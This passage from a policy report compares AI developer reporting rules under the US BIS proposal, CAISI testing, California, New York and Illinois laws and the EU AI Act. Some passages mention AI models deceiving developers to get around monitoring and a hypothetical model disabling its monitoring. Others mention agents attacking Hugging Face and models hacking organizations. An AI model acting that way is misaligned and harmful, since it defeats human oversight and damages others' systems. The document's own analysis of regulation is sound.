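By then the administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October officials planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more influence and money. It is now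 harder for a company deciding how much to disclose to know who will see the information.

The executive branch can make changes like these easily because no statute establishes the center. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. The committee's record shows that he also withdrew a proposal to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed.

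Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader House draft would authorize $300 million over three years and let the center pay some experts more than normal government salaries. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

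IFP assumes that a technical employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 in total. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing power. IFP thinks a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all the tasks in the administration's AI plan would need $84 million. IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its estimates may be high, but the administration itself requested $27 million for 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported.

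### Whether capacity has to come first

Bullock expected agencies to learn how to interpret information by collecting it. CAISI's record gives this some support. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments on a small budget, according to Tom's Hardware, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. But CAISI learned by testing models with specialists it already had. An office with nobody who can understand the reports it receives may not learn from collecting them.

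The UK institute's record is evidence for building capacity first. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. This is only a rough comparison, because companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. Still, the UK institute has several times CAISI's money and staff, so one would expect it to find more.

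The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for 370 more enforcement positions, which gave him a reason to emphasize the staff shortage. If he was right, another stream of reports would have helped BIS little until it hired more people.

FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth, and proposes a new national laboratory, which could take years to set up. The government could rely on private testers until then, but Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Congress may also see little reason to pay for experts when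 there is no information for them to analyze. Bullock told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might come suddenly after "some scary thing happens."

An agency needs secure storage before it receives reports, because a leak can't be undone, but it can build expertise as the reports come in. BIS could have started with facts that take little skill to interpret and would do limited harm if stolen, such as whether a company planned a training run above the threshold and whom to contact about it. It could have added test summaries as it hired people to read them, and left detailed security plans at the companies, where inspectors with security clearances could read them. The drawback is that officials would have learned late, or from only a few inspections, how well the companies were protecting their model weights.

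## After the revocation: reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under that order, so that they could suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

The revocation did not withdraw the proposed rule, which also rested on the Defense Production Act. An agency can drop a proposal by publishing a notice or by stopping work on it.

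BIS apparently did not publish a notice in the first months. The spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the Commerce Department's list of rules in progress, still had the AI reporting requirements under "Final Rule Stage," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The article appeared in September, more than seven months after the revocation. The listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish the rule, because agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next. The agenda also included a plan to rescind Biden's AI diffusion rule on chip exports. BIS needed to repeal that rule because it had already issued it, while the reporting rule was only a proposal with no binding force.

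The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026, but its introduction names no individual rules. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal since September 2025, or what happened to the companies' answers to the January 2024 survey.

By then several states were writing their own laws. California, New York and Illinois adopted broad reporting laws for frontier developers. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

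### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Unlike the BIS rule, it explicitly counts fine-tuning and other later training toward that total.

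Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But a laboratory that is funded by investors and has no revenue does not count as large, however capable its model. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

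SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary.

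The company can also change those promises. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of a weaker commitment after the company has begun to act on it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why.

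A model that only the company's staff use needs no transparency report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law does not entitle the office to see the assessments themselves.

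### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

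The definition of a "critical safety incident" builds on this. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

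A near miss can qualify only if it involves deception of this kind. If foreign spies copied the weights of a leading model, the company apparently would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless somebody got hurt. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet the reporting threshold.

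A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

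The office will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027. With so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company a report came from.

### California's whistleblower channel

SB 53 gives some employees the legal protection that Palisade Research thought a BIS channel might have to operate without. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's reporting chapter. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

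The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding them from anyone they accuse.

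These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who sees something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It repeats most of California's definitions word for word, along with the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports.

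New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's addresses, its owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it and everyone who did in the previous five years. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

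A company that does not register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes. The Paypers reported that the state opened its registration portal in November 2026 and that a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that did not register.

New York also shortened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose an engineer finds convincing logs on March 1, 2027 showing that a model has deceived its developer and disabled its monitoring, and the company confirms this on March 10. New York's report would be due on March 4, though the "or" might let the company argue that it had until March 13. In California, if "discovering" the incident means confirming it, the report would be due on March 25.

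New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more than that. In all three states, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

DIGIT has more freedom than California's office to ask for information. It can make rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information about what followed an incident and copies of companies' safety frameworks. DIGIT could add a question to every company's reports, but this would take months because making a rule in New York normally involves public notice and comment.

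Two other provisions might be quicker to use. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office," which DIGIT could read as permission to add questions about models or safety tests. A court might disagree, because everything the act lists for the statement concerns the company's identity, ownership and contacts. The main contact must also receive inquiries from DIGIT, but the act does not explicitly require anyone to answer them.

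### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must register from January 2027 and renew every year. They must report incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, and the law sets no other starting point for the deadline. Developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare.

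The main addition is a requirement that, from January 1, 2028, each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying.

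The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the act's rules on its framework and disclosures, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. An auditor could find that a company fully complied with a weak framework. The required audit also does not cover the separate section on incidents, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

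The company receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. They can request access, but the company may redact the version it shows them. State officials therefore see roughly what the public sees, unless a company volunteers more or they obtain the full report another way, such as in a lawsuit. The legislature evidently thought officials might obtain unredacted copies, because it exempted any they hold from public records requests.

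The Illinois act and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as going beyond California's protections for whistleblowers. California protects employees more in one respect, because it lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry penalties, so an employee would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, although the state's general labor law protects some disclosures about dangers to the public.

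### The state laws beside the BIS rule

The table compares the three laws with what BIS proposed in 2024.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | BIS proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Training runs above 10^26 operations and large computing clusters, with no revenue test |
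| Published content | Safety framework, transparency reports | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | None |
| Content for officials | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus registration details | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Planned training and clusters, red-teaming results, security of weights, other safety information |
| Timing | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; summaries usually quarterly | Incidents in 72 hours or 24 hours; summaries usually quarterly; registration every two years | Same as New York, but registration every year; yearly audits from 2028 | Quarterly notices; answers within 30 days |
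| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency; incident and audit reports also go to the attorney general | BIS |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt from public records requests | Same | Same, plus unredacted audit reports | Confidential under section 705(d) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Same as New York | Civil and criminal penalties |
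| Agency's own questions | No express power | By making a new rule, and possibly on the registration form | Possibly on the registration form | Yes, in any questionnaire |

Suppose officials read in a transparency report that a new model "rarely" gave useful help with a pathogen, and want to know how many attempts it took to get that help. BIS could have asked in its next set of questions and required an answer in 30 days. California's office can ask, but the company can decline. DIGIT could write a rule requiring such figures from all covered companies. The Illinois agency could try adding the question to its registration form, which must also contain "all the information required by the Agency," but it would face the same doubts about the scope of that phrase. An attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but not simply to learn more about a test result.

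The states will also learn about new models later than BIS would have. Suppose a large developer decides in March 2027 to start a 35-day training run on June 1. Under the BIS rule, its notice would have been due on April 15. Under the state laws, officials learn from the company's registration that it develops frontier models, but not which ones it plans to train. The run ends on July 5 and staff begin to use the model. If the company next sends its summary of internal risks on September 30, officials may first learn of the model then, 87 days after training ended. Even then, the model might not be in the summary if the company had not yet assessed it.

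None of the three laws requires the owner of a large computing cluster to report it, so a cloud provider that trains no frontier models has no duties under them. BIS, however, did not propose incident reports, employee protections or public disclosure. Researchers and journalists can check a published framework against what a company does, which they could not have done with confidential answers to BIS.

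### Overlapping duties

Critics object that each new state law adds a different set of duties for the same companies. The client alert on New York's amendment calls the result "another unique state standard." Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws effectively apply to any major frontier developer in the world, because they cover models that people in these states can use.

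The shared definitions answer much of this objection. A developer can write one framework and one transparency report for all three states, and use the strictest deadline everywhere. The extra work is mostly registering twice, paying two sets of fees and filing the same incident report in three places. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. It had earlier reported that legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. The companies' support suggests that the largest developers find the burden acceptable, but it is weaker evidence about a company that has only just passed $500 million in revenue.

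States can still interpret identical wording differently. Officials in California might decide that a deceptive model did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," while officials in New York decide that it did. The definitions may also diverge, because from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and New York and Illinois would not have to adopt any changes California makes.

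All three states would let a federal standard replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal standard that is roughly as strict or stricter, and a company that meets it satisfies the state's duty to report incidents, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if the standard included comparable audits. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that might create such a standard, according to Tam. The federal government has also tried to discourage state laws with an executive order that put states' broadband funding at risk, Government Technology reported when Hochul first signed the RAISE Act.

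### Can the states use what they receive?

California and Illinois assigned the reports to emergency-management agencies, which are used to receiving urgent calls, but judging the quality of a safety test takes different skills. New York chose its financial regulator, which already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The state created a new office there, which still has to build its expertise.

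New York and Illinois address the cost of administering their laws by charging large developers, so the money does not depend entirely on each year's state budget. California's SB 53 has no such fee. Outside experts can also share the work by reading the published frameworks and transparency reports and telling officials what looks wrong. In Illinois, auditors will do some of the checking.

This help does not extend to the confidential summaries of internal risks, which may describe a company's most capable models. State officials who cannot interpret a summary need to show it to someone who can. New York's act expressly lets DIGIT send the summaries to other government bodies, which could include CAISI. California and Illinois allow their agencies to pass on incident reports, but their sharing provisions do not mention the summaries.

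## The European Union's power to demand information

The AI Act, a 2024 law, lets the European Union send a developer its own questions and fine it for a misleading answer, which California, New York and Illinois mostly cannot do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Those rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, it has to wait until August 2027, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network.

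Most of the differences between the two designs exist because BIS wanted to survey an industry, while the Commission wants to know whether companies are obeying the Act.

### When a company has to come forward

The Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk," those that are among the most capable and could cause harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the BIS threshold. The smallest cluster covered by the BIS rule could perform that many operations in about three days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B both exceeded the EU threshold but fell well short of the BIS one.

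In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met." Developers can estimate compute in advance, so the two weeks may start before training does. The company that found a better training method on April 20 and immediately began a 29-day run would have had to notify the Commission by about May 4, with two weeks of training left. Under the BIS rule, it could have waited until July 15.

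The company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. For example, it could have designated OpenAI's o1-mini, which probably fell below both thresholds. But it would first have had to notice the model, which is easier after release than before. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

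The Act leaves two gaps that the BIS rule would have filled, at least for American companies. It does not require the owners of large computing clusters to report them. It also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a developer that uses a model only internally could argue that it has no obligations to the Commission.

### Documentation and incident reports

Under Article 53, a developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, including the results, and keep that documentation up to date. It has to send the documentation to the AI Office only if the office asks. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

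The Commission can amend the annex as technology changes without a new law, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Act therefore combines a standard form, which the Commission can revise slowly, with individual questions that it can send quickly. This is close to the combination that suited the BIS rule best.

*Article 55* also requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay." The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies a little less afraid to report, although the Commission can still investigate what they tell it.

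### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with feedback from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to The Decoder. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

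The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes with a standard form for technical documentation, covering the model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, among other things. Signatories promise to have this information ready when they put the model on the market and to keep earlier versions until ten years after that date, so officials could check in 2035 what a company had written about a 2025 model. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs and must give its legal basis and purpose.

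Signatories do not wait for a request before sending their safety reports. Before a company puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on how it identified, analyzed and reduced the risks, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, lists four risks that companies must always manage:

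- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The speaker compares the reports to system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Model reports go to officials instead, so companies can include details they would not want an attacker to read. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories should also use at least state-of-the-art methods in most cases. That standard rises as methods improve, without changes to the Code.

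The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first incident report:

| Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the 15 days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines come from the Code, not from the Act itself as BCLP states, so a developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed number of days. The cybersecurity category would presumably include the theft of a leading model's weights, which California's law covers only if someone is hurt.

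### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

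A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing does not earn a company a legal presumption of compliance, although CSET writes that it does. Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European standards, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

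### How a request works

The developer whose report said that a new model "rarely" gave useful help with a pathogen could refuse to tell California's officials how many attempts that took. The Commission can make it answer under the European Commission's *Article 91*, in these steps:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It can skip this step.
2. The Commission sends a request that gives its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information it wants, sets a deadline and warns of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Here the purpose would be to check whether the company had properly assessed the risk under Article 55.
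3. The company must answer. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.
4. If the company needs longer, it can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission decides whether the delay would harm the investigation.

A request under Article 91 can cover the documentation the company already has to keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The word "necessary" is the main limit on the Commission. For example, the Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask how many people a developer plans to hire if it only wants to study the European job market.

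A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work, which includes warning the AI Office about systemic risks. The panel must justify its request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to its tasks. This route could be useful for asking about a new danger that does not yet suggest a particular breach of the Act.

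### From questions to tests

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient for judging compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. In the second case, it can test the model without first sending the company questions. In either case, it must consult a board of member states' representatives before it begins.

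Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can require a company to give evaluators access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including any level of access that its own employees have. In the pathogen case, evaluators could presumably test a version without its safeguards. They could then make 10,000 attempts instead of relying on the company's 1,000.

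The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a company that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them. The Commission may hire outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out many of the people who know how to test these models. CAISI faced the same difficulty when it hired its director from the industry.

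The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while New York's largest penalty for a violation is $3 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, giving a misleading answer or breaking the underlying rules, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

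Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer that thinks a question is unrelated to compliance could therefore refuse to answer and let the court decide, but it would risk a large fine.

### The EU's powers beside the BIS rule

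The table sets the BIS proposal beside the Commission's powers.

| | BIS proposal | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom officials can question | US persons with large training runs or clusters | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
| When | After a quarterly notice | At any time |
| Subjects | Four listed topics and any others BIS adds | Required documentation and anything else necessary to assess compliance |
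| Stated purpose | Not required in each questionnaire | Required in each request |
| Time to answer | 30 days | Set in each request |
| Inadequate answer | Corrected version due in 14 days | Possible fine or test of the model |
| Power over the model | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The EU's power is more flexible in timing. After a surprising event in mid-July, the Commission could write to a company the next day, while BIS would have had to wait for the October 15 notices before sending new questions, unless it could present them as clarifications of earlier answers. The Commission can also vary its deadlines, allowing five days for a simple fact and two months for a large collection of test records.

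The Commission's questions are easier to challenge than BIS's would have been because they have a stated purpose. BIS had to stay within a broad idea of national defense, but it did not have to explain how each question related to it. The Commission can still ask about a wide range of subjects, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, sale and use. MIRI had wanted BIS to ask about employees who had recently left a developer. The Commission could probably justify that question as a check on whether the company protects its model from theft. It would have more trouble justifying MIRI's question about the electricity contracts for each computing cluster.

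A power to check compliance is poorly suited to the planning that BIS had in mind, such as deciding whether to invest in countermeasures. The Commission might still learn the relevant facts while checking a company's safety tests, and Article 91 does not expressly forbid it to use them for other purposes. OpenAI wanted BIS to fix the same weakness in its proposed rule by limiting how it could use the information it collected.

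Like the BIS rule, Article 91 would let officials send one developer a much longer list of questions than they send its rivals. But they would have to state a lawful purpose in writing each time, which would give the developer a written record it could use in court.

### Who else might see the answers

The Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything the Commission obtains under Article 53, including trade secrets. According to Recital 167, these rules should also protect public and national security. Under Article 78, authorities must request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. BIS probably could not have promised to delete the data it collected.

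The EU system can also expose developers' confidential information, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. Under the July 2026 regulation, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including any documents from rival developers. They have to keep the contents from their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. But an expert who has read a competitor's security plan will still know what it says when they start their next job.

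Companies must send documents digitally, with a secure electronic signature. The signature shows who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it, but does not by itself stop unauthorized people from reading it. The regulation leaves the technical details of transmission to later specifications.

### The first requests

The European Commission planned to use "technical compliance dialogues," which the AI Office had been holding with developers since 2025, before making formal demands. It called the dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It would use its new powers if the dialogues were not enough.

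The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within four weeks of gaining them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published on August 26, reports a spokesman's statement that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, which is evidently too late given the earlier report.

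Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other, for summaries of training data and details of how companies comply with copyright law, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or taken part in the dialogues. Borak's report does not separate the two groups, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

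The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests in an interview with Euractiv. She said they did not cover every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). On October 9 she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both American companies had signed the whole Code, so signing evidently does not exempt a developer from formal requests.

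The requests followed several incidents in which AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hacked other organizations. The safety questions fit those events well, although the Commission may have planned some of the questions earlier. By October 11 the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

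### Objections from companies and Washington

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an over-reach, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. The Commission responds that the Code is voluntary and saves signatories paperwork. A large company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it then has to persuade the Commission some other way that it complies with the Act.

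Google DeepMind and Anthropic renewed the argument after the hacking incidents, calling for safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight, as Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They argued that industry practice changes quickly and that common standards could prevent a "race to the bottom." In October, Virkkunen replied to the general complaint about speed, saying that the Act can keep up because it covers a model's whole life cycle, and that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

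Virkkunen's argument is more convincing on information. The Commission can change its questions whenever it likes, and the Code already refers to the state of the art instead of naming particular tests. An industry standard could improve those tests, but officials would still need a way to find out whether a company had run them. The developers' point is stronger for safeguards, where a regulator may not know which ones work.

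Companies also have reason to answer cautiously because the officials who receive their answers can take a model off the market. In urgent cases the Commission can block a release before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the company has broken the Act. Virkkunen has suggested that some companies' warnings about their own models may be marketing, but added that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. That remark could discourage developers from describing bad test results frankly.

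The Commission's power is weakest over models that companies choose not to offer in Europe. In July 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). Article 92 now lets it demand access to models that the Act covers, but it may still have to negotiate for access to a model that its developer has kept off the EU market.

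## Government access to models before release, 2026

US officials test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this in August 2024, a month before BIS proposed its reporting rule. On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as all the major US frontier developers, though that leaves out Meta.

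By then CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. The announcement omits how long the evaluations took and whether any developer changed a model because of one. The center has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so outsiders have little information for judging the program.

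### Testing compared with reporting

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer who got around the model's refusals could do. A developer could report these results itself, but officials would have to trust its choice of tests. CAISI can give five companies' models the same tasks and compare the results. It can also use classified knowledge, such as which steps in building a weapon are hardest.

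Testers can also watch how a model reaches its answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and neither a report that gives only the success rate nor a government test that checks only the booking would show the mistake.

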